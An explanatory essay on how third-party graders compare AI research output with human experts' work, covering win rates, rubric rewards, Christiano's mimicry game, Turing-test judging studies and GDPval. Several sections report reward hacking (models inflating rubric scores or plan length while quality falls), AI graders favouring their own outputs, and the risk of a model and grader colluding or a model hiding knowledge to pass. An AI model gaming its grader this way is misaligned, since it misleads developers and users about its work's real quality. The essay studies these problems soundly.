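# Third-party graders that compare an AI's work with a researcher's

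## What the researcher, the model and the grader each do

In third-party grading, a human expert and an AI system do the same task separately, and a third party compares the two results and scores the AI system. Its developers can use the scores to train it further, and anyone who wants to use its work can use them to judge how far to rely on it.

The *model* is the AI system under test, the *researcher* is the human expert, and the *grader* is the third party. A grader can be a person or a second AI system. Much of the literature uses "judge", "evaluator" or "verifier" for the same role.

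Suppose a researcher is asked whether a blood test predicts which patients will respond to a drug. The researcher searches the literature, finds eight trials and hands in four pages with references after a week. The model gets the same question and the same literature, and also produces four pages. An assistant removes the names, marks the answers A and B in random order and passes both to the grader. Two of the eight trials enrolled the same patients, so counting them separately overstates the evidence. Neither trial report mentions the overlap, and only someone who compares the recruitment dates and the hospitals will notice it.

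The closest real case is *OpenScholar* (2024), from a team led by Akari Asai at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. The team built an AI system that looks up papers before it answers. Scientists wrote answers to 108 literature questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine, taking an average of 56 minutes each. Sixteen experts then compared the human answers with those of three AI systems, picking one from each pair or declaring a tie. Twelve of the experts had also written answers, so the team made sure that nobody graded their own questions. Grading took about five minutes per item, so graders could notice that an answer was thin or badly organised but were unlikely to find out that two trials shared their patients.

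Some studies have no third-party grader. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the researchers who wrote two human papers reviewed what AI agents had produced on the same subjects, and gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a six-point scale. Such a reviewer knows the problem better than any outsider, but is also grading a competitor. The reviewers' objections were at least specific. One pointed out that the agent had concluded that no signal could work after trying a few without success.

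### Which is better, and which is the model's?

A grader given answers A and B may be asked to judge which is better, or only to guess which one the model wrote.

The author's name can distract a grader from judging quality, so careful studies hide it. In a *blind comparison*, the grader does not know which work is the model's. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on work from 44 occupations, gave professionals the original request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work to rank. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) also hid which AI agent had produced each output when human experts ranked them.

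In blind grading, the organisers withhold names, but graders may still guess who or what produced the work. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their graders may have recognised some models by style, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

When the question is authorship, the grader only has to guess who wrote each text. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) gave a student researcher 120 introductions to scientific papers, half by the original authors and half by Claude. The student read them one at a time, without knowing the proportions, and rated each on a five-point scale from "sure it is human" to "sure it is AI". Such a test is easier to mark than one that asks which answer is better, because the organisers know who wrote each text but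 nobody has a comparable record of which answer is better. Paul Christiano based a three-player training game on the authorship question in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*.

The two questions can have different answers. If the researcher and the model both count the overlapping trials twice, the grader may be unable to tell their answers apart, even though both are wrong. If only the model spots the overlap, the grader may recognize its answer for that reason. People are not very good at guessing anyway. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review of such tests, includes one in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, where random guessing would get half. Such a result shows that readers struggle to tell who wrote a text, but it does not show whether the content is good.

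### Counting the verdicts

A single comparison is weak evidence, so studies collect many and report a *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which the grader preferred the model's work. Ties complicate this measure. Suppose the blood-test researcher and the model both answer 20 questions, and the grader prefers the model on 9, prefers the researcher on 7 and calls the other 4 ties.

| How ties count | Calculation | Win rate |
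|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 9 / 20 | 45% |
| Wins plus ties | (9 + 4) / 20 | 65% |

The model won 45% of the twenty comparisons, the researcher won 35%, and the other 20% were ties. The model therefore won more often than the researcher, though less than half the time, and it won or tied in 65% of comparisons.

Published figures also differ in how they treat ties. The smaller version of the OpenScholar system won 50.8% of its comparisons with human experts, tied 12.3% and lost 36.9%. When the study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, the University of Washington announced that scientists preferred the system's answers 51% of the time. That figure counts only wins, so the other 49% includes ties as well as human wins. In *GDPval*, the headline result for Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in that 2025 test, was 47.6% including ties, although the paper's appendix defines the win rate as the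 share of model work that graders rated better. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) makes the inclusion of ties clear by calling its measure a "win-tie rate". It also credits the model with the full dollar value of a task when there is a tie, so the treatment of ties directly affects its economic estimate.

The *agreement rate* is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. Professionals in *GDPval* agreed with each other 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) showed experts pairs of AI-written research reports with the sources hidden. An AI grader matched individual experts' verdicts 68% of the time, while the experts matched each other 58% of the time. That comparison used ten pairs of reports, and the 95% interval around the 68% runs from 54% to 80%.

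Two graders who choose between A and B at random will agree on about half the items, so 58% agreement is only slightly better than chance. Even a high rate doesn't show that the graders are right, since two graders who both overlook the shared patients can agree perfectly.

### The researcher's work as a yardstick

A test with an answer key doesn't need a researcher's work for comparison. *Ground truth* is the answer that a test treats as correct, whatever any grader thinks of it. *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* (Huyen, 2025) gives the example of fraud detection, where analysts label a set of transactions as fraudulent or honest in advance and developers compare the model's predictions with those labels. The labels serve as ground truth, but they are themselves expert judgements.

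An open-ended question can't have such a key because it has too many good answers to list. The blood-test question, for example, has thousands of acceptable four-page answers. Huyen gets around this by comparing answers, since someone who can't score a song out of ten may still know which of two songs is better. A researcher's answer is useful for comparison because it shows readers what a competent person produces in a week.

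*Human researchers are superior to large language models* compared six AI chatbots with a medical team's own published review of a prostate cancer therapy. Using its own review had a practical advantage. The team held all the raw data, so it could compare people and chatbots at every stage, from the literature search to the draft.

But in that study the published review served as both the record of human performance and the reference standard. A chatbot that departs from the review therefore loses marks even where the departure is an improvement, unless somebody goes back and checks. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compares AI output with the ideas, experiment designs and write-ups behind 152 human papers. It says openly that a higher score means closer resemblance to what the humans did, and the score doesn't measure whether they chose well.

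Suppose the researcher misses the overlap between the trials. If the model misses it too, the grader calls a tie or decides on the prose. The grader is then right that the model is about as good as the researcher, but the verdict gives no information about whether the blood test works. If the model catches the overlap and leaves out the duplicate trial, a grader who checks the dates will reward it, but one who doesn't may well penalise it for covering seven trials when the researcher covered eight.

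A win rate against a researcher is relative, so the researcher's mistakes affect it. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that their estimates of the time and money models save don't account for the possibility that the human's work is unsatisfactory. Huyen adds that some questions should never be put to a preference vote, such as whether mobile phone radiation is linked to brain tumours.

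### How a grade becomes a reward

A verdict can serve as a *measurement*, which goes into a report and leaves the model unchanged, or as a *training signal*, which changes the model. Huyen notes that developers use the same preferences to rank models and to train them.

Models are trained on grades through reinforcement learning. In the version used in the studies below, the model writes several answers to the same question and the grader gives each a numerical reward. The training program then adjusts the model's internal parameters so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely. It repeats this over thousands of questions. The program relies only on the reward and doesn't check the answers against the trials or the patients. Anything that raises the reward therefore becomes more common in the model's writing, whether that is checking recruitment dates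 or only appearing to check them.

The number can come from a comparison, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Often it comes from a *rubric*, a written list of conditions that the grader checks one by one. A rubric for the blood-test question might give 3 points for checking whether trials share patients, give 2 for reporting the size of each trial, and deduct 1 for recommending routine use without evidence. A common formula adds the points for each desirable item the answer meets and each undesirable item it avoids, then divides by the total for all items, which is 6 here. An answer that reports the sizes and avoids the unsupported recommendation but misses the overlap gets (0 + 2 + 1) / 6, or 0.5. If a careless grader sees the word "patients" and ticks the first item as well, the same answer gets 1.

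Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model this way to write research plans. Another AI model extracted research goals from published papers, with ten rubric items for each goal. A frozen copy of the original model graded each plan against the rubric, which the model in training did not see. The reward was mainly the share of items that the plan satisfied. In early runs the plans grew much longer, because a longer plan touches more items and AI graders tend to score longer answers higher. The team had to set a length limit and penalise plans that exceeded it.

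For the measurement Goel and colleagues turned to different graders. Human experts spent 225 hours on the evaluation, and preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the research goals. Without that check the rising reward would have been hard to interpret. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the difficulty as a sum:

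*grader's score = true quality + the grader's biases + random error*

Training pushes the model's score up. If satisfying the grader's biases is easier than improving true quality, the model raises its score by satisfying them, while quality stays the same or falls. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observed reward hacking as it developed. They trained a model on medical and science questions using a cheap AI grader, GPT-4o-mini, and had a panel of three stronger AI models from different companies check the credit it gave. At regular intervals, they took the rubric items for which the model had just begun to earn credit and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. Over the course of training, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger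 grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not climb. Before training, the cheap grader's verdicts on individual items had matched the panel's majority 83% of the time in medicine and 76% in science. Its most frequent error was to give credit for an item that required two things when the answer supplied only one.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the panel is not ground truth either. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a study of a countermeasure, explains why the panel's scores are still useful evidence. A grader that is always too strict by the same amount lowers all its scores equally, but this cannot make its scores fall during training while the other grader's rise. A panel that marks down some habit the model picks up during training could produce that pattern, so outside evidence is needed as well. Mahmoud and colleagues found some on HealthBench, a separate medical test, where the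 model trained with the cheap grader improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. Its training reward did not reflect this decline and was still at or near its highest when training ended.

### Who or what should grade

Proposals for filling the grader's place fall into five views:

- an AI grader that only has to tell the model's work from the researcher's, and never judges quality
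- human experts in the field
- AI models that judge quality directly, with or without a rubric
- a judge weaker than the model, who hears AI systems argue opposite sides and decides between them
- measured results, such as a new trial of the blood test, in place of anyone's opinion of the text.

Third-party graders differ in whether they can detect what matters, such as two trials with the same patients, whether they favour one side, and whether they can collude with the model to give it a grade it does not deserve. They also differ in how their reliability can be tested, which is difficult because they are used when no answer key exists.

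## An AI grader that only has to tell the two apart

An AI grader can help train a model just by guessing who wrote each answer. Paul Christiano, then a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, explained how in his Arbital post *Mimicry and meeting halfway*.

The post is undated, but Christiano probably wrote it in 2015 or 2016. He describes generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, as a recent proposal, and he thanks the Future of Life Institute for a grant. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016), a page dated September 2016, lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for Christiano's project on human oversight.

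Christiano wanted to combine two ways of training an AI system. In the first, a human approves or rejects what the system does, which is reasonable while the system is too weak to fool the human. In the second, the system imitates the human, which is reasonable once it is capable enough to do so. He worried about systems in between, which might be able to manipulate a human but not imitate one.

### Hugh, Arthur and Eva

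The game has three players. Hugh is the researcher, Arthur is the model, and Eva is the grader, a second AI system. In each round Hugh and Arthur do the same task, and Eva guesses which output came from whom. If Eva is right, Eva gets +1 and Arthur gets −1. If Eva is wrong, the payoffs are reversed.

Arthur needs no description of the task, because its only aim is to pass as Hugh. Hugh has to complete the task every time, but he does it in the way that looks most like Arthur's work. Rounds continue until Eva can't tell the two apart, Arthur can't pass as Hugh, or Hugh can't complete the task while looking like Arthur.

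Hugh's effort to resemble Arthur is the "meeting halfway" of the title. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, another of Christiano's posts, explains why plain imitation isn't enough. In its example, a person takes about three seconds to stack blocks and succeeds 95% of the time; otherwise the pile collapses. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the same blocks, but its collapsing piles look just like the person's. Because the person occasionally fails but never succeeds slowly, the robot's best imitation, by several natural measures of similarity, is to fail every time. In the three-player game, Hugh can solve this by slowing down to ten seconds himself.

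### The payoffs in numbers

Suppose there are three ways to write up the blood-test trials. The first compares recruitment dates and hospitals in a table, the second makes the same comparison in a paragraph, and the third skips the comparison and counts all eight trials. Hugh uses these with probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and Arthur with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Eva sees one answer at a time, which is equally likely to be Hugh's or Arthur's.

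Eva does best by naming whichever player uses the method more often. How often that works depends on the *total variation distance*, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. To calculate it, add up the differences, ignoring their signs, and halve the total:

*distance = ½ × (|0.7 − 0.2| + |0.3 − 0.3| + |0 − 0.5|) = 0.5*

Eva's best accuracy is one half plus half the distance:

*accuracy = ½ + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75*

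Arthur loses a point in 75% of rounds and gains one in 25%, so its expected payoff is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5.

Hugh never skips the comparison, so whenever Arthur skips it, the grader can tell the work is Arthur's. Arthur can improve by always including the comparison and using his other two methods in the same proportion as before. Hugh can then make his work more like Arthur's by writing more paragraphs and fewer tables.

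| Stage | Hugh | Arthur | Distance | Eva's best accuracy | Arthur's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| Arthur stops skipping | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.3 | 0.65 | −0.3 |
| Hugh adapts | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

If Eva sees both answers side by side, each one gives her information about the other, so her starting accuracy rises to 0.825. Her accuracy still falls to 0.5 once the two players use the same methods equally often.

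In this example, training has taught Arthur to check for shared patients, even though nobody told Eva that the check mattered. Eva only had to notice that Hugh always does it. But the game doesn't correct errors that Hugh also makes. If Arthur finds an overlap that Hugh missed, Arthur will lose the point and learn to stop looking.

### Abilities that Hugh and Arthur share

Christiano says this training can achieve at most the *intersection* of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities, meaning the tasks that both can do in the same way. In his example, Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, so the intersection includes no way of moving, even though both can move.

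More exactly, the intersection can do a task unless Eva can learn to label each successful way of doing it "Hugh" or "Arthur" so that Hugh can't learn to succeed by any method labelled "Arthur" and Arthur can't learn to succeed by any method labelled "Hugh".

The argument for this limit starts with a case where training has stopped and Arthur still can't do the task. Hugh always succeeds, and by assumption Eva can tell success from failure, so she can tell Hugh from Arthur. Arthur hasn't found any successful method that Eva would attribute to Hugh, and Hugh hasn't found one that she would attribute to Arthur. The definition rules out this division of the successful methods, so training shouldn't get stuck there if the intersection can do the task and all three players learn well enough.

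The intersection may be much weaker than either player alone, which is a serious limitation if the goal is better research than Hugh could do. To address this, Christiano suggests giving Hugh AI assistants. If Hugh had software that compared the dates of every pair of trials, he would catch the overlap, and Arthur would then have to catch it too. Each trained system could help Hugh train the next, a process Christiano calls *bootstrapping*. He admits he is less certain how often it would work here than in his scheme based on human approval.

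### Consulting Hugh only occasionally

If Hugh had to repeat every task, Arthur would save him no work. Christiano therefore proposes a version in which Arthur usually acts alone and the game takes place only now and then:

1. Arthur receives the information about a situation and chooses an action. Most of the time the action simply goes ahead.
2. Sometimes, either at random or because another AI system suspects a mistake, everything pauses before the action takes effect.
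3. Hugh studies the situation without seeing Arthur's action. He can question Eva, which hasn't seen it either, about how it will judge.
4. Hugh produces an action of his own that achieves what he wants and is likely to pass as Arthur's.
5. Eva sees both actions and guesses which is which, with the same payoffs of +1 and −1.

Arthur always assumes that the round will take place and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. Hugh therefore influences even decisions he never looks at, provided Arthur can predict what Hugh would have done.

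Christiano argues that only Hugh optimises for real-world consequences in this game, when he decides how to do the task. Arthur gets a point only when Eva mistakes its work for Hugh's, not when a hospital adopts the blood test or a reader finds the answer convincing. An elaborate plan to influence the hospital would therefore help Arthur only if it looked like something Hugh would do. The same reasoning applies to the research plans that Goel and colleagues' model wrote, which grew longer during training. A grader who likes length rewards long plans, but if Hugh writes short ones, a long plan would show Eva which work is Arthur's.

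Hugh is also unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, it can treat that action as a sign that the work is Arthur's. The operators can then block any action that Eva rates as probably Arthur's.

This removes one source of danger, and developers can keep retraining Eva on correct labels, which is easier than correcting a grader that judges quality. But Arthur still earns the point with any trick that Eva never learns to notice, so it is under pressure to find one. The argument also assumes that Eva tries to expose Arthur, but two AI systems might cooperate instead.

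### Generative adversarial networks and apprenticeship learning

The game extends two existing methods. In a *generative adversarial network*, a program called the generator produces imitations of real data, such as photographs, and another called the discriminator learns to tell them from the originals. Arthur corresponds to the generator, Eva to the discriminator and Hugh to the source of the originals. Unlike a collection of photographs, Hugh can change how he works to help Arthur. Christiano thinks this help matters most when good work is much harder to produce than to recognise.

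The other method is from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2004 paper by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, also by Christiano, matches it to the game almost exactly. Hugh is the expert who demonstrates a skill. Eva is a program that scores behaviour with a weighted sum of its measurable features. It chooses weights that separate the expert from every strategy Arthur has tried so far. Arthur is a reinforcement learning program that looks for a new strategy that scores as "Hugh" under those weights. Eva and Arthur take turns until no weights separate the expert from a mixture of Arthur's strategies.

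Abbeel and Ng called the weighted sum a reward function, though they stressed that it need not be what the expert cares about. They also assumed that the program could do as well as the expert on any weighted sum, and Christiano uses a video game to show what happens when it can't. An expert player sometimes collects a star, which the program can't learn to do. Eva may then learn to label anyone who collects a star as human. Arthur spends its training trying to collect stars and scores very few points, even though it could have matched the expert's score. Under Christiano's rules, the expert looks at what Eva has learned, stops collecting stars and keeps playing for points. Eva then has to find another difference, and the process repeats.

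In both methods, Eva has to remember Arthur's past strategies. Suppose Eva trains only on Arthur's current style and learns that tables are a sign of Arthur's work. Arthur switches to paragraphs, Eva learns to look for paragraphs instead, and Arthur switches back to tables. This cycle could repeat indefinitely, with Eva losing each time. Christiano recommends training Eva on all past strategies with equal weight and rewarding Eva for being unpredictable.

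He also notes that Abbeel and Ng's method can never outperform the expert and copies every quirk that the features can measure. Giving the expert AI tools would raise this limit, but he calls it an open question whether the approach can make full use of what AI systems can do.

### Telling success from failure

The game works only if Eva can tell a successful answer from a failed one, even though Eva doesn't grade quality. Suppose Hugh compares the trials, while Arthur only claims to have compared them and reports no overlap in a convincing paragraph. The two paragraphs have the same style and length, and only someone who looks up the dates can see that Arthur's is false. If Eva doesn't look them up, Eva will guess at random and reward Arthur as much for a made-up comparison as for a real one. When quality is the only difference between two answers, guessing who wrote which is as hard as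 judging which is better.

AI safety researchers call this difficulty the informed oversight problem, and human graders face a version of it too. But Eva has the advantage of unlimited practice on correctly labelled examples. This helps if false claims leave some trace in the text, or if Eva can open the trial reports and has time to check them.

### How well judges do in Turing tests

No study that has become standard evidence in this debate has yet run Christiano's full game on research tasks, but the game resembles the *Turing test*. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed that a human interrogator exchange written messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is the person.

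Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the test with 284 participants, who were students in San Diego and people recruited online. An interrogator exchanged messages with a human and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then judged which was the human. Some of the AI systems had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. GPT-4.5 passed as the human in 73% of its games with that persona and 36% without it. Llama 3.1 passed in 56% with it and 38% without it. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, passed in 23%. In a later series of fifteen-minute games, GPT-5 with the persona still passed in 59%.

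Judges also struggled in smaller or simpler tests. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Finnish test of 36 games in which 47% of final verdicts were right, 44% were wrong and the rest were undecided. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with one partner, human or bot. Players identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when the partner was a bot.

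Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games. If it had been indistinguishable from a person, they would have picked it about half the time. Reversing all their verdicts would have given the right answer in 73% of those games, so the conversations contained a usable difference that the interrogators misread. Eva learns from its mistakes, so it could reverse the interrogators' rule.

Arthur might also learn the wrong things if Eva relies on the cues that people used. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and the reason they gave most often for a verdict was the witness's language style. One of their more accurate reasons was that a witness *didn't* know something. An Eva that picked up this cue would reward Arthur for hiding what it knows, which is undesirable in a research assistant.

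A grader of research usually reads finished work and can't question its author. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) tested judges in that position by giving GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 109 students 500 transcripts of earlier Turing tests, half with human witnesses and half with AI. The original interrogators, who could ask questions, had been right 65% of the time. The students were right 49% of the time, GPT-4 36% and GPT-3.5 31%. The two AI judges gave the same verdict on 69% of the transcripts, so they often agreed on wrong answers.

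Newer AI judges do much better. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI judges 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment and asked which conversation in each pair was with a human. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on how probable each word is, got 89% right. The best general-purpose models were much more accurate than the original interrogators, but only somewhat better than chance (50%) when the AI witness had a persona.

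| Judge | All pairs | AI without persona | AI with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Original interrogators | 55% | 69% | 40% |

Results depend heavily on the material. In *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?* (2025), AI judges identified at least 92% of undisguised AI answers to computing questions. On the spoken dialogues in *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine AI judges averaged 45%, compared with 73% for people, and several of them labelled almost everything human. Models in *Know Thyself?* (2025) mostly labelled their own text as not their own. A judge that gives the same label almost every time can score well on one kind of text but is useless for telling two kinds apart.

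In all these tests, the human witnesses behaved like themselves or tried to seem human. None tried to imitate the machine, as Hugh would, so the tests cover only part of the game.

### Keeping pace with Arthur

Eva has to be roughly as capable as Arthur. If Eva catches every attempt, they all earn −1, and Arthur has no above-average attempt to learn from. If Eva is too weak, Arthur can win with poor work. Christiano points out that experiments with generative adversarial networks had already shown the need for this balance.

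Hager and colleagues' results suggest that an AI grader's ability to tell an AI's work from a researcher's may be hard to maintain. One set of written instructions for the AI witnesses lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 96% to 59%. The best judges were also newer than the systems they judged and may have seen similar outputs in training, so their scores are weak evidence of whether a judge can detect a model of its own generation.

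However, the general-purpose judges had no practice on the task, whereas Eva would have a great deal. Hager and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a much smaller language model, on labelled conversations from the same collection. It then scored 78%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 without such training. But its test conversations involved the same AI systems as its training conversations, and a specialised detector can fail on something unfamiliar. GPTZero was right only 59% of the time about ELIZA, which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified every time.

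### Explaining Eva to Hugh

Hugh can only make his work more like Arthur's if he understands which features distinguish the two. With Abbeel and Ng's weighted sums, he might just read the weights and see that stars count heavily. A modern AI grader has billions of internal parameters, too many to read in this way, so Christiano suggests three alternatives: detailed feedback so that Hugh can learn by trial and error, a grader with a more transparent design, or training Eva to explain its guesses. He adds that Eva can settle on its classifier before Hugh starts work, so Hugh only has to study that one.

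Explanations would help with cues like slang or a missing table. They would help less with GPTZero's cues, since a researcher can't see from his own paragraph what probability a language model would assign to each word. In a more extreme case, *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) compared news summaries written by models with ones written by people, and found that a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, clearly separated the two even when the summaries were very short. With access to such a signal, Eva could be very accurate and still give Hugh nothing he could act on. He might have to let an AI assistant rewrite his answer until it passed as Arthur's, and then check that the new version still dealt correctly with the overlapping trials.

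## The case for human experts as graders

A human expert can notice a missing check that nobody thought to list as a requirement. Suppose the grader of the blood-test answers has run trials and has seen a hospital include the same patients in two papers. She will check the recruitment dates before she believes any total. Eva would learn to check them only if Hugh did and Arthur didn't.

In most fields, good work is roughly what experienced practitioners would accept from a colleague. An expert applies that standard directly, including the parts that nobody has managed to write into a rubric.

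Experts can also be held accountable for their verdicts. If a hospital adopts the blood test because an expert approved the evidence, the hospital can ask the expert to explain the verdict, and a careless expert can lose work or reputation.

Finally, an expert learned the subject differently from the model. An AI grader may have read the same texts as the model and picked up the same mistakes. A doctor, for example, has also learned from patients, colleagues and failed projects that nobody wrote up, so she is less likely to make the model's errors. She may well share the researcher's errors, though, since they trained in the same field.

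### How OpenAI built GDPval

OpenAI relied on experts at almost every stage of GDPval, which it announced in September 2025. Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the mostly digital occupations that earn the most in total wages. They recruited people with at least four years of experience in the occupation, and the average recruit had 14. Applicants had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and fewer than one in ten contributed tasks.

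Each expert turned a piece of their own work into a task, with a request, often with reference files, and the finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times, partly to check that someone else in the occupation could complete it with the information supplied. OpenAI released 220 of the 1,320 tasks, and those 220 took a professional about seven hours each on average.

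OpenAI hired more professionals from the same occupations to grade work on those 220 tasks. They worked blind and spent over an hour on each comparison. Every model attempted each task three times and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 verdicts per model.

| Model | Share of comparisons won or tied against the professional |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% |
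| o3 | 35.2% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% |

The Claude figure includes ties. The other four come from the appendix, which defines them as wins only, but they probably include ties too, because the news site CoinGeek reported 38.8% for GPT-5's wins and draws combined. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 also took part and finished behind Claude. The winning model was made by a competitor of the company that ran the test, so the organisers evidently didn't tilt the result towards their own models.

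The graders' written explanations show why a model won or lost, which a win rate alone doesn't. The graders liked Claude's layouts and GPT-5's accuracy. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they hadn't followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost most often because of bad formatting.

In response to the formatting complaint, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a long prompt telling it to check its work, mostly for visual faults. The prompt got rid of the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. The experts weren't wrong to reward the change, since a client would also prefer a readable PDF. But a model can evidently raise its win rate with expert graders without understanding the task any better.

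Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, all of which had counted equally in the win rate. These experts most often judged GPT-5's work usable but not as good as the professional's. They rated it bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time, including about 3% for catastrophic failures such as a wrong diagnosis. In about another 23% of ratings, the new expert disagreed with the original grader and thought GPT-5 had done better.

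### OpenAI's automated grader

GDPval's measure of agreement gives half credit when one grader sees a tie and the other doesn't. Each verdict becomes a number, which is 1 if the model's work is better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human's is better:

*agreement = 1 − |first grader's number − second grader's number|*

The experts' agreement with each other averaged 71% on this measure. Graders who picked one of the three verdicts at random would average 56%.

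OpenAI's automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five points below the rate at which the experts agreed with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and don't consider the automated grader a full substitute, even though the gap looks small next to the savings in time and money.

One reason to use human experts is that the automated grader agreed with them less about capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that AI models often favour their own answers. The lower agreement may also arise because strong models produce work close to the professional's, which makes the choice harder for any grader. The experts did agree with each other less about strong models than about weak ones. But the automated grader came closest to the experts' own level of agreement on models from other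 companies, so harder choices are probably not the whole explanation.

The automated grader had no internet access, could run only one programming language, lacked some fonts and processed sounds other than speech poorly. OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable for such reasons.

### Who grades GDPval now

Several recent studies use GDPval's tasks without its human graders. In *Joules-to-GDP*, from October 2026, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite compares each AI system's work with the professional's. Human experts graded the work of only one model, GLM 5.2, as a check. They agreed with Gemini in 23 of 32 comparisons (72%) about whether the model's work was at least as good as the professional's. With so few comparisons, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between about 55% and 84%.

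*WorkFactory* (October 2026) reports results on a variant called GDPval-AA, in which an AI grader compares AI systems' submissions without knowing which system produced them. The results are Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a 400-point gap means roughly ten wins for every loss. The highest-rated model in the study's table, WorkPilot-27B, has 1612 points, and Qwen3.6-27B has 975. That gap is large, but it compares only two AI systems, so we can't tell from it whether an accountant would have done better than either.

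Other teams don't compare the AI's work with a professional's. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) reports rubric scores on 201 of the tasks, excluding the 19 that involve media such as video. In *BRIDGE* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scores each piece of work from 1 to 5 without seeing the professional's version, and a 4 counts as success. *BRIDGE* calls the result "at best a proxy" for expert preferences.

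A GDPval score from 2026 can't be compared directly with Claude's 47.6%, because it may come from a different grader and may not be based on a comparison with human work.

The obvious reason for the change is to save time. At over an hour per verdict, grading one model the original way takes about 2,000 hours. A modest training run, with 5,000 questions and eight answers to each, would require 40,000 verdicts, or about twenty years of full-time work for one expert.

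### Researchers who grade work on their own question

GDPval's graders knew the occupation but had not seen the tasks before. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Peter Kirgis of Princeton University and colleagues instead chose graders who had already spent months on the exact question. In their method, called a *shadow evaluation*, an AI agent gets the central question of a human paper that isn't public yet, so it can't look up the answer. The paper's authors then review the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

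Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when data have changed too much for a certain kind of model to handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for the model's own use and separate credits for experiments.

| | Personas | Changed data |
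|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Both overall scores are clear rejections. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the personas paper, found the choice of experiments "bizarre" and suspected that the agent had made its choices after seeing results. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the other paper, objected that it drew a sweeping negative conclusion from a few failed attempts. Both complained that the important points were obscured by the writing.

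Kirgis and colleagues chose this method partly because ordinary peer review is unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

The agents' AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human experts. One of them, like the human expert, complained that the personas agent had studied "hand-picked" traits. But the AI reviewers listed the serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important, adding caveats when they should have started again. The human experts were better at identifying which faults invalidated the paper.

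### Can the authors be impartial?

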